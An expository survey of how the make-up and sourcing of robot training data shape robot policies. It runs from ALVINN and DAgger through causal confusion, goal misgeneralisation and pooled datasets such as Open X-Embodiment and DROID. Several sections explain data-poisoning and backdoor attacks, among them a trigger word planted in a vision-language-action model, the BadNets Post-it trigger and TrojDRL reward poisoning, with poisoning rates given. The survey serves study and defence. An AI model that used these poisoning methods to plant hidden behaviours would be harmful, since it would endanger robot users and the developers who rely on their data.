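# How the composition and provenance of training data shape robot behaviour and vulnerabilities

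## How robots learn from data and who supplies it

A robot policy is a function that maps what a robot senses, together with any instruction, to the robot's next actions. Engineers long wrote these functions by hand, but research groups and companies increasingly train them on data such as recordings of people steering robot arms, videos people film of their own hands, web images and simulated runs. The data shapes how the robot behaves, including the mistakes it makes in an unfamiliar room. Much of it also comes from strangers, who might be able to change the robot's behaviour by tampering with the data.

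The simplest way to train a policy is behaviour cloning, in which the policy learns to predict the action that a demonstrator took in each recorded situation. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers build them by taking a vision-language model, a network already trained on web images and text, and training it further to output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, a 2023 Google model, and represents a policy as a probability distribution $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings at time $t$, and $A_t$ is a short run of future actions.

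### One demonstration, from the bench to the fleet

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, taught a low-cost robot arm to pick up a blue Lego brick and put it on a black square. They did this to test an attack, but their work also illustrates most of the ordinary training pipeline. An operator steered the arm by moving a second "leader" arm, a form of teleoperation, while one camera recorded from about 60 centimetres above and another from the robot's wrist. They saved the recordings with LeRobot, an open-source robotics library. Each demonstration, or episode, lasted 15 seconds. They collected 400 episodes, trained on 320 and kept the other 80 for testing.

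Every episode also needs an instruction, such as "Place the blue Lego on the black square". In a small project somebody can type it in, but at a larger scale people get careless or leave the job to a machine. *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) describes the small open VLA that Bühler and Schutera used. Its training data came from public datasets, in which some instructions read "task desc", "Hold" or "Up" and others were missing. The team gave a vision-language model sample frames and the old instruction, and had it write a new one. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports the same step for more than 100,000 hours of recordings, which a captioning model labelled in roughly two weeks. The policy therefore learned from instructions that were mostly another model's account of what happened, and no team could have read more than a small fraction of them.

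The contributor then uploads the dataset to a host such as Hugging Face. Shukor and colleagues selected 481 datasets from the site, about 22,900 episodes, filtering by robot type, episode count, quality and frame coverage. A camera named "laptop" might show the view from above, from the side or from the wrist, depending on who had set it up. These inconsistent names hurt pretraining, so the team renamed the cameras by hand. By the time anyone trains on an episode, its text and layout may both differ from what the contributor uploaded.

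Actions are also recorded inconsistently in larger pools such as Open X-Embodiment, which combines data from many laboratories. *REKI* (2026) reports that units and control conventions vary between sources, and that the same robot can appear under several conventions. Training an earlier open policy, described in *Octo* (2024), required aligning the gripper signals so that +1 always meant open and 0 always meant closed. A dataset left in the opposite convention would have taught the policy to let go where the demonstrators had gripped.

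The developer pretrains a general model on the finished mixture and saves its weights as a checkpoint, which others can download and train further. Bühler and Schutera fine-tuned the public SmolVLA checkpoint, continuing its training on their own small dataset for 100,000 steps. Their policy for one Lego brick therefore draws on 320 episodes that they recorded, about 22,900 that strangers recorded, and whatever web data went into the underlying vision-language model. The Xiaomi team separated the stages more sharply. It pretrained on data from people carrying handheld grippers, with no robot present, and used about 10,000 hours of material, mostly robot recordings, only in the second stage.

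Once a policy runs on working robots, its runs can become training data. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of up to 96 robots that pool their experience. An operator marks each run as a success or a failure, and the policy learns to imitate the actions in successful runs. The system also uses the last few seconds before a failure to find similar moments in successful runs, then trains on those moments more often. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3% without any new human demonstrations. The drawback is that what the whole fleet learns to imitate now depends on the operators' labels.

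In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) run a comparable loop on 16 two-armed robots, but use reinforcement learning, which trains a policy towards a reward. The reward is 1 for a run that ends in success and 0 otherwise, so a wrong verdict on a run directly alters the reward. *Physical AI* (2026) observes that such loops have worked best where the robot can easily detect success, as in grasping, because a gripper can register whether it holds anything. A robot has no such signal for whether a kitchen is tidy, so a person or another model has to judge.

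### What the loss settles and what it leaves open

Behaviour cloning has a compact formula. Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, treat the training set $D$ as a mixture of $k$ sources $D_1, \dots, D_k$, each with a weight. With the instruction $\ell$ written out, the loss is

$$
L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell,a)\sim D_i}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)\big], \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1 .
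$$

The term in brackets is close to zero when the policy gives the recorded action $a$ a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the weighted average small. Many recent systems instead minimise a substitute loss that still has the recorded action as its target. The Xiaomi team, for example, states its aim as maximum log-likelihood but trains with an ordinary regression error plus a flow-matching loss, which teaches the network to turn random noise into the recorded actions.

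A developer who pools all the data without choosing the weights $w_i$ weights each source by its size. The Octo developers sorted their 25 datasets into more and less diverse, doubled the weight of the more diverse ones and reduced the weight of a few repetitive ones. In Xiaomi's second training stage, the company's own robot recordings make up about 72% of the hours but 85% of the samples. Images and text without robot actions make up about a tenth of pretraining for both Xiaomi's model and the one in *Rho* (2026).

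Experts often rely on judgement to decide how much weight each dataset gets in training, and their judgement can be poor. Hejna and colleagues computed the weights automatically, and policies trained with them did 32% better than policies trained with weights that experts had picked. However, their method is sensitive to how the robot's actions are scaled. In a toy test, they had it weight real robot data against data whose actions they had replaced with random noise. It gave the noisy data 94% of the weight under one way of scaling the actions and 16% under another.

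Data composition is what each $D_i$ contains and how large each $w_i$ is. Provenance is the record of who produced each $D_i$, how, and what has happened to it since. Provenance does not appear in the formula, so training on identical files would give the same policy whether a careful laboratory or a saboteur supplied them. It matters because nobody can watch 100,000 hours of video, and knowing who made and handled a dataset is often the best evidence available about what is in it.

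The formula also contains no term for what the developer wants. A policy has no objective beyond what its data, loss and pretraining imply, and several objectives can fit the same demonstrations equally well.

Suppose every training scene has a red block to the left of a blue block, and the instruction is always "pick up the red block". One policy might learn to reach for the red block, and another for whichever block is on the left. If each gives a probability of 0.99 to the block it reaches for, both have a loss of $-\ln 0.99$, about 0.01, on every episode, and a million more episodes of the same kind would not distinguish them. If the blocks are swapped, the policy that reaches for the left-hand block picks up the blue one.

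If 1% of the training samples show the red block on the right, the colour policy's average loss is still 0.01. The position policy's loss is $-\ln 0.01$, about 4.6, on each swapped scene, which raises its average to 0.056, or to 0.47 if 10% of scenes are swapped. A few counterexamples are enough to give the two policies different losses, and their weight determines how strongly training penalises the wrong rule.

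Without counterexamples, the demonstrations fit more than one rule equally well, and something else determines which one the policy learns. Pretraining may favour colour, since a vision-language model has been trained on many images of red things paired with the word "red". But the instruction never varies in this dataset, so a policy can ignore it and still fit the demonstrations. The design of the network and the randomness of training also affect the result, and I know of no way to predict it from the data alone.

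Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that predicts the right action in training but does not determine it. Camera angle and table colour can be such features, just like the left-hand position. Kadam and Parsa note that policies trained on long observation histories can also learn to rely on cues that do not cause the correct action. The Xiaomi team may have found a case within its own network. Performance fell when the module that generates actions had access to a rough action prediction from another module. The team suspects that the first module was copying the prediction and making too little use of the images, and it cut the connection.

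### Who can change the data

The people who supply robot training data are increasingly paid by the hour. *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) follows workers who earn $80 for two hours of footage of their own chores. It also counts more than 40 state-owned centres in China where people operate robots through virtual-reality headsets. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India to film* (Hadid, 2026) reports that people across India are also paid for household footage. According to *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026), one supplier, Micro1, has about 4,000 contributors in 71 countries who send in more than 160,000 hours of video a month. Three weeks earlier, the Los Angeles Times had reported 1,000 people in 60 countries, so either the workforce is growing very fast or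 the two counts differ in what they include.

Plenty of others handle the data after them. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a non-profit foundation for software security, lists the places where an attacker can alter training data: in storage, in transit, at the supplier, and in operation where a system learns from its own use. A supplier can also deliver a trained model that already carries the damage, and insiders can do much of this too. For a robot policy the points of access look roughly like this:

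| Stage | Who has access | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Operators, home workers, whoever writes the task list | Actions, objects, camera positions, which tasks appear at all |
| Labelling | Annotators, developers of captioning models | Instructions, where an episode starts and ends |
| Storage and upload | Contributors, hosting platforms, intruders | Any file, even after others have begun to use it |
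| Mixing | Data engineers, authors of conversion scripts | Units, camera names, filters, the weights $w_i$ |
| Pretraining | Model developers, suppliers of web data and software libraries | The general model and its checkpoint |
| Fine-tuning | The firm that adapts the robot, the checkpoint's supplier | The task data, the starting weights |
| Deployment | Owners, maintenance staff, whoever sends updates | The installed model, cameras and settings |
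| Reuse of field data | Operators who mark outcomes, people near the robot | New episodes and their success marks |

Most of what goes wrong at these points is not deliberate. The red block on the left is an accident, because the operator followed the instructions and happened to set the table the same way each time. An instruction that reads "task desc" is the result of careless collection, where somebody skipped a step that would have taken a few seconds. An attack requires someone who means to change the robot's behaviour. OWASP uses that intention to define what counts as a security issue, so it excludes accidental false data, though it acknowledges that the risk is real. The distinction may not matter to the robot's owner when the arm reaches for the wrong block, but it matters for defence because an attacker can study the developer's checks and choose a flaw that passes them.

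Sensible rules can also skew the data. Reviewers refused to pay one couple in Pasadena for a cooking video because steam had blocked the view, and the couple have avoided steamy dishes since. This is only one household, but Yang quotes the founder of another supplier, Objectways, as saying that only about half of the submitted footage is usable. Discarding that much footage greatly affects which kitchen scenes a robot learns from.

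Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. It can degrade a policy's everyday behaviour, which OWASP calls sabotage and considers relatively easy to detect, because it shows up in ordinary testing. It can also plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger may be a word, an object, an image pattern or a position of the robot. If the trigger appears only in the attacker's episodes, no other episodes show a different response to it, so the policy with the lowest loss does the normal task without the trigger and the attacker's action with it. A backdoor can therefore coexist with good clean performance, meaning performance when no trigger is present.

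The poisoning rate is the share of poisoned examples among all training examples. Bühler and Schutera used the word "!Imperio" as their trigger, and their larger dose was three poisoned episodes alongside 320 clean ones, a rate of about 1%. The rate in training can differ from the rate in a dataset because each source is sampled according to a weight. If a source supplies a share $w_i$ of the training samples and a fraction $r_i$ of its episodes is poisoned, it contributes a poisoned share of $w_i r_i$. A dataset with 1% poison therefore contributes 0.05% to a pretraining mixture where its weight is 5%, but the full 1% when it is the only source for fine-tuning. Bühler and Schutera leave open whether the share or the absolute number of poisoned episodes matters more in large robot datasets.

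## Early imitation learning and the first poisoning attacks, 1988 to 2021

Vehicles learned wrong rules from their training data long before anyone tried to poison a robot's training data. In November 1988 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University presented ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a modified Chevrolet van along a road. He trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes because photographing real roads in enough different conditions seemed impractical (Pomerleau 1989, *ALVINN*). The network took in a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarser laser range image, passed them through 29 hidden units and chose among 45 steering directions. It drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through the campus woods.

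The training scenes strongly affected what the hidden units responded to. When every simulated road had the same width, a typical unit responded to a whole road, or to two or three possible roads, at particular positions in the image, but when the widths varied, a typical unit responded to one edge of the road. Pomerleau considered this an advantage because training on the data produced useful features and saved programmers months of work.

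Pomerleau also saw that the network could learn from the training data to copy one of its previous outputs instead of using the image. That output indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and the network received its previous value as an input. The value rarely changes from one image to the next, so copying it would nearly always have been correct. Early in training, Pomerleau replaced that input with random values, which forced the network to use the image.

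### Why good driving teaches no recovery

A network trained on simulated scenes of gently curving roads did badly when the real road turned sharply, and generating convincing scenes of multilane or off-road driving would have taken far more elaborate software. Pomerleau therefore began training the network on live camera images while a person drove, using the person's steering as the correct answer.

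Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* identifies two problems with this method, which is called behaviour cloning. First, a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network gets no examples of steering back after drifting to one side, which it will sometimes do when it drives. Second, if the driver finishes on a long straight stretch, the network receives a run of nearly identical images and loses what it had learned about curves.

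He used software to generate the missing examples. It made 14 altered copies of each camera image, so 14 of every 15 new training images were synthetic. The copies shifted the view by up to 1.25 metres and rotated it by up to 6 degrees, making the van appear to be elsewhere on the road or pointing the wrong way. For each copy, the software recalculated the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for.

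Pomerleau dealt with the repetition by keeping a pool of 200 images and choosing which ones to discard. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version in which each batch of 15 new images replaced the ten that the network already handled best and five chosen at random. He included the random five because the driver occasionally steered wrongly for a moment. The network could not fit those examples, so discarding only easy images would have kept them indefinitely and slowly filled the pool with mistakes. Selecting robot data by how hard it is to learn creates the same problem, since difficult examples and wrong ones can look alike.

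After training on about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road it had not trained on.

Pomerleau's networks still learned things he had not intended. He trained one on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side when he sent it back the other way, with the ditch now on the left. He found that its hidden units detected the road only weakly and relied mainly on the position of the ditch. The shifted images had not helped, presumably because the ditch moved along with the road in every one. Pomerleau concluded that his networks tended to rely on any image feature that consistently accompanied the correct steering, and that the remedy was to train them on a wider variety of situations.

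### How errors compound, and how DAgger changes the data

Two decades later Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage the missing recovery examples can do. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and in situations that the expert gets into, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability $\epsilon$. Let $J$ be the total cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Then the learned policy $\pi$ and the expert $\pi^*$ satisfy

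$$
J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon .
$$

The square comes from two factors of $T$. The policy has $T$ opportunities to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about $\epsilon$. That mistake can put it in a situation for which it has no examples, where it may get every remaining step wrong, up to $T$ more. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, independent mistakes would add 0.1 to the expected cost, but the bound allows 10. At 1,000 steps it allows 1,000, which is every step of the run. This is a worst case, and the cost is lower in many tasks, but Ross and Bagnell also constructed a problem in which it does grow with the square of the length.

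More demonstrations of the same kind may not help much, because $\epsilon$ measures errors only in situations the expert encountered. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) changed the source of the data with a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The developer first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. That policy then runs the task, mistakes included, and the expert supplies the correct action for each situation it reaches. The developer adds these examples to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats.

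After enough rounds, DAgger's extra cost is at most roughly $uT\epsilon_N$. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy over the situations that the learned policies visited, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, for example by straightening a nudged cup, $u$ stays small and the bound grows in proportion to the task length $T$. If the mistake can't be undone, as when the cup smashes, $u$ can also grow with $T$ and DAgger's advantage disappears.

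Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell after 15 rounds. DAgger also clearly outperformed behaviour cloning in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player often ended up pressed against an obstacle, and the data contained no examples of what to do there.

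The Mario experiment also suggested that a policy's own mistakes can be poor training data. In the best version, the expert took some of the actions during data collection, and its share halved every round. The resulting policy travelled an average of 3,030 units on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Without the expert's help after the first round, the average was 2,980. The difference is small, but Ross and colleagues suspect that the unaided policy filled the early dataset with images of Mario stuck in one place.

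Pomerleau created his recovery examples by distorting images, which works for a van on a flat road but would be much harder for a robot hand working among loose objects. DAgger collects real recovery examples, but the learner has to act and make mistakes, and an expert has to label the situations it reaches with the correct actions.

### The brake light

A policy can also fail because its observations contain too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second sees the same image with the dashboard hidden. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so the first network can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian in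 the road. But the light is an effect of braking. When a network that has learned this rule drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network does not brake while the light is off. The second network has to use the pedestrian to predict braking, and it drives better.

Causal confusion is the mistake of treating something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause. It is a form of shortcut learning. Testing on held-out recordings does not expose it, because the light predicts braking in those too.

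De Haan and colleagues recreated the situation in the car thought experiment using simple control tasks and Atari games. They trained two policies of the same design on the same demonstrations, but gave one an extra piece of information, the expert's previous action, which they printed as a small number on the game screen. Both policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out data. When they played, the policy with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the other or never caught up. In Pong, it scored worse despite having the lower prediction error.

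They found the same pattern in another team's results for a simulated car in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Giving the policy the car's recent path improved its predictions of the expert and made its driving worse:

| Input | Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
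| Without it | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The results vary widely, especially for collisions, so I would trust their direction more than their exact size. Even so, the policy with the lower prediction error drove worse.

De Haan and colleagues proposed to find the true causes by experiment. If an observation has $n$ separate features, each may or may not influence the expert, which gives $2^n$ possible explanations. They trained one network to act under any of these by hiding random sets of features during training. They then tested the explanations, either by asking the expert about situations where different explanations led to different actions or by letting the network act under each one tested and comparing the scores. They report needing far fewer expert answers than DAgger did.

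*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) objects that this evidence came from simplified environments with a misleading feature added by hand, and focuses instead on a version of the problem that arises naturally. A policy that receives several past frames can often infer what the expert just did, and repeating that action is usually right because actions change slowly. Pomerleau had guarded against much the same problem when he scrambled the road-brightness input.

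A model can rely on the wrong features even when it learns from people's comparisons of whole runs instead of recordings of their actions. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes research on three robot tasks in which a model learned a reward from people's preferences between pairs of runs. The reward still depended on the wrong features, even with large numbers of comparisons.

### The coin at the end of the level

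*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that specifying the reward directly, as developers do in reinforcement learning, does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended objective. It used CoinRun, a platform game in which a character has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for the coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced the game to test whether agents could cope with new levels, and the supply of levels was effectively unlimited. The terrain varied widely, but the coin was always at the far right.

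Agents trained on these levels played well. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it, avoided the hazards competently and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but gets a low reward because it appears to pursue some other objective. The kart, by contrast, fell off the track because it had not learned to steer back.

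Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably on levels where it could be anywhere, and larger shares helped further. This fits the example of the red and blue blocks in the previous section, where a few counterexamples were enough to give two rules different losses. The training levels already differed in thousands of ways, but "go to the coin" and "go right" worked equally well in all of them until the coin's position varied.

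The amount of variety needed seems to depend on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. In a maze game, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

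It is also hard to tell exactly which wrong rule an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent had one network that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The second network's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. If the first network had learned "get to the wall", the agent should have stopped there, but it went straight through in all 114 trials. The two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin, although they were trained together on the same levels. The coin still had some effect on the agent, which missed it somewhat less often than a player would have if the coin had been invisible.

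In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not established whether the goal was defined by colour or by shape, so the gem was not clearly the wrong choice.

### Attackers begin to choose the data

Meanwhile, security researchers were asking what someone could achieve by deliberately altering training data. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes of examples. Their attacker could add examples to the training set but could not change existing ones. They also assumed that the attacker knew the learning algorithm and the existing data. They conceded that knowledge of the data was generally an unrealistic assumption, but noted that an attacker might be able to use similar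 data instead.

The attack calculates how the boundary would shift in response to a new, wrongly labelled example, and adjusts that example to cause as many errors as possible. It was tested on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs shown, one added image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, and did considerably more damage than an ordinary mislabelled image. These runs are selected examples on a very small training set. Results varied a good deal across many runs, but the average error grew steadily as more images were added.

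An ordinary accuracy test would expose an attack like this. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) looked for damage that such a test would miss. Their attacker either trains a network for a customer or publishes a trained model for others to download. The customer specifies the network's design and checks its accuracy on private images, but the attacker controls everything else, including all the training data, and can alter as much of that data as they like.

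Gu and colleagues trained a network to recognise American traffic signs and added a backdoor whose triggers included a yellow Post-it note. The trigger caused the network to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. On signs without it, accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point, so a customer testing the network would probably have accepted it. After they retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered accuracy by 25% on average. A robot developer who fine-tunes somebody else's checkpoint could inherit a backdoor in the same way.

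In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) extended backdoors from classifiers to agents that act. They considered two attackers, neither of whom can change the network's design or the learning algorithm. The stronger one runs the training for a customer and can alter the agent's observations, actions and rewards. The weaker one supplies only the training environment, such as a game or simulator, and can alter only the observations and rewards.

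Kiourti and colleagues tested their attacks on six Atari games, using a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in a corner of the screen as the trigger. In the targeted attack, the altered rewards favoured one chosen action whenever the patch was present. The stronger of the two attackers also replaced the agent's own actions at those moments. Altering 20,000 of 80 million training observations, or 0.025%, was enough for a targeted attack. Without the patch, the attacked agents played about as well as normally trained ones, but their play collapsed when it appeared. Making an agent act at random required more altered data than making it take one chosen action.

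The percentages from these experiments are not comparable. Poisoning about one image in a hundred damaged a simple classifier. Kiourti and colleagues needed to poison only one observation in 4,000, but that came to 20,000 observations. Bühler and Schutera's three poisoned robot episodes were a much larger share of a much smaller dataset. The Atari result shows that an attacker who controls rewards does not need to control actions, which matters for the robot fleets that now learn from operators' success marks.

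### What the accidents and the attacks have in common

In the ditch, brake light and coin cases, more than one rule fit the training data, and the model learned one that its designers had not intended. A backdoor exploits a similar ambiguity in the test data. The poisoned training examples establish how the network should respond to a Post-it note, but on the customer's clean test images, a network that always reads signs correctly gives the same answers as one that does so except when there is a note. The attack on the support vector machine fits this description less well, since the false digit moved the boundary and caused errors that anyone could measure.

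Accidental flaws in training data are easier to correct than deliberate ones. Langosco and colleagues knew that the coin had always been on the right, so they knew to move it. To correct a backdoored sign reader, its owner would need to train it on stop signs with yellow notes on them, labelled as stop signs, but would have no particular reason to think of that trigger.

Later work on robots has confirmed the main qualitative findings. *GABRIL* (2025) still treats causal confusion as a common problem in behaviour cloning, and tries to reduce it using records of where the human demonstrator was looking. The Xiaomi team suspected copying inside its own network, which would be related to the copycat problem. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have also found shortcuts in VLAs trained on pooled robot data, and have planted backdoors in VLAs.

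The figures of 2% of levels and 0.025% of observations come from video games in which an agent can practise millions of times. They give little guidance on how many counterexamples a robot needs, or how many poisoned episodes it can tolerate, when people have to record each episode by hand.

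## Laboratories pool their robot data, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Google researchers published RT-1, a policy trained on demonstrations recorded in an office kitchen with 13 robots over 17 months. Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024), in *DROID*, count 130,000 episodes in that collection but only two scenes, their term for distinct places where a robot works. With so few scenes, a policy can easily learn to rely on something that never changes, as Pomerleau's network relied on the ditch.

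Robot researchers mostly can't add variety to their training data by downloading more of it, as developers of language models can, because an episode needs the robot's actions as well as the images, and ordinary web videos don't include the actions. In 2023 they tried to get around this by starting from models that had already learned about objects and words from the web, and by combining the recordings that different laboratories already had.

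### What RT-2 learned from the web

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) trained vision-language models with up to 55 billion parameters to write robot actions as text. Each dimension of the arm's movement was divided into 256 steps, so an action became a short string of whole numbers such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127". The training data combined the kitchen demonstrations with the models' original web material, which included captioned images and questions about pictures. The team sampled the robot data more heavily to balance the two in each batch, and found that models trained on the mixture generalised better than models trained on robot data alone.

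The robot's physical skills were limited to those in the demonstrations, but the web data affected what it used them for. For example, it could put an object on a particular number or icon, although the robot data contained no such task. When the team had the model write out its reasoning first, it could choose a rock as an improvised hammer and an energy drink for someone who was tired.

Nobody had demonstrated that last choice. The model learned what a tired person might need from text and pictures on the web, and a different collection of web pages might have led it to offer water. Brohan and colleagues also list recognising people among the model's abilities. A robot trained this way could therefore also learn prejudices about people from the web, and a developer could not detect them by checking only the kitchen demonstrations. This is an inference from how the training works, and measuring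 the effect would require tests in which the robot has to choose between people.

### Sixty datasets in one format

In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into a collection of more than a million episodes from 22 types of robot, including single arms, two-armed machines and four-legged ones. They argued that each dataset was too narrow by itself, but that the combined data would cover a much wider range of robots and surroundings.

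They converted everything to RLDS, a file format that can accommodate different numbers of cameras and kinds of action. This made the data easy to load, but the contents remained uneven. Most of the skills are versions of picking something up and putting it down. The Google robot and the xArm supply the most episodes because of a few very large datasets, while the widely used Franka arm appears in the most scenes.

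The team trained its own policies on the 12 datasets it had at the time, which covered nine types of robot arm. It picked one camera view from each dataset and expressed every action as seven numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening. It did not align the coordinate systems, and the numbers could stand for positions or velocities, depending on how the original laboratory controlled its robot. The same seven numbers could therefore produce very different movements on different robots.

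A policy trained on this mixture must infer which robot it is controlling, mainly from the camera image. Training therefore favours learning to tell the laboratories apart. This is easy because their datasets barely overlap visually, as Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) later found in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*.

O'Neill and colleagues trained two policies on the pooled data. RT-1-X used RT-1's 35-million-parameter network. RT-2-X used the 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2, and about half of its training data came from the web. They ran 3,600 trials on six robots. For five laboratories with small datasets, they compared RT-1-X with the model each laboratory had built for its own data. RT-1-X did better in four of the five cases, and its average success rate was 50% higher.

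The small network did worse where a laboratory already had plenty of data. These are the success rates on the two large datasets, Google's kitchen data and Bridge, a collection recorded with a small arm called the WidowX:

| Test | RT-1, that dataset only | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge tasks, tested at Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| Bridge tasks, tested at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
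| Google kitchen skills | 92% | 73% | 91% |

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that RT-1-X was too small to fit so much varied data. RT-2-X roughly matched or beat the single-dataset policy everywhere, but it was far larger and had web pretraining, so the table does not isolate the benefit of data from other laboratories' robots.

Comparing RT-2 with RT-2-X, which had the same size and the same kind of web training, comes closer to isolating the effect of pooling. The researchers gave the Google robot tasks whose objects and skills appeared in the Bridge data but not in the robot's own data. RT-2 succeeded 27.3% of the time and RT-2-X 75.8%. When the researchers left Bridge out of the pool, RT-2-X's success rate dropped to 42.8%. On a separate test with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, the two models performed about the same, at 62% for RT-2 and 61% for RT-2-X.

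The Google robot gained skills that people had demonstrated on a different robot, and lost many of them when one dataset was left out. This is a good argument for pooling, but it also gives anyone who trains on pooled data reason to care about mistakes made in other laboratories.

Web pretraining mattered even more than Bridge did. A 5-billion-parameter version trained from scratch on robot data alone scored 0% on the transferred skills and 1% on the unfamiliar surroundings. The same network scored 48.7% and 47% when it started from web-trained weights and then trained only on robot data. Mixing web data into that later training gave 44.4% and 52%, no clear improvement. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that mixing had helped the original RT-2 because the kitchen data was so much less varied.

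### DROID and the search for more scenes

Khazatsky and colleagues objected that pooling narrow datasets still covers few places. They counted about 300 scenes in Open X-Embodiment's 1.4 million episodes, and set out to record a smaller dataset in far more rooms.

| Dataset | Episodes | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 kitchen data | 130,000 | 2 |
| Bridge, second version | 60,100 | 24 |
| Open X-Embodiment | 1.4 million | 311 |
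| DROID | 76,000 | 564 |

They counted a scene as new only if the robot's workspace changed substantially, for example when they moved the robot to another room. Rearranging the objects or changing the tablecloth did not count.

Fifty people at 13 institutions spent a year recording DROID's 350 hours of data in 52 buildings. They all used the same equipment, a Franka arm on a wheeled desk with three cameras. At each new scene, the operator typed in every task that seemed possible, and the software picked one at random for each episode. This kept operators from favouring easy tasks or nearby objects. The software also occasionally prompted them to shift the desk, move a camera, change the lighting or add and remove objects. An operator usually recorded for about 20 minutes before moving to a new scene.

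Using random prompts to vary a kitchen serves the same purpose as moving the coin in CoinRun, but Khazatsky and colleagues varied several details at once, so they did not need to guess which one a policy might rely on. However, Xing and colleagues found that DROID is still several orders of magnitude less visually diverse than the datasets used to train vision models.

To test the dataset, the team recorded 50 to 150 demonstrations for each of six tasks, such as closing a waffle maker or cooking lentils. They then trained policies on batches drawn half from these demonstrations and half from either DROID or Open X-Embodiment. The policies trained with DROID had a success rate 22 percentage points above the next best method under familiar conditions, and 17 points above it when the team added distracting objects or swapped the object to be handled. Each figure comes from ten runs per task.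 The test robots had the same hardware as the robots in DROID, which must have helped, so the number of rooms can't explain the whole gap.

Another experiment tested the effect of variety separately from quantity. The researchers trained policies on 7,362 episodes from the 20 scenes with the most recordings, and others on the same number of episodes chosen at random from the whole dataset. The policies trained on the random selection coped better with unfamiliar conditions. This is the stronger evidence that additional scenes help, because the robot, the operators' instructions and the amount of data were all the same.

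### Who decides the mixture

O'Neill and colleagues released policies trained with dataset weights that experts had picked by intuition. Hejna and colleagues report that the developers of Octo and OpenVLA, two open policies from 2024, also chose their datasets and weights by a subjective sense of what was "interesting".

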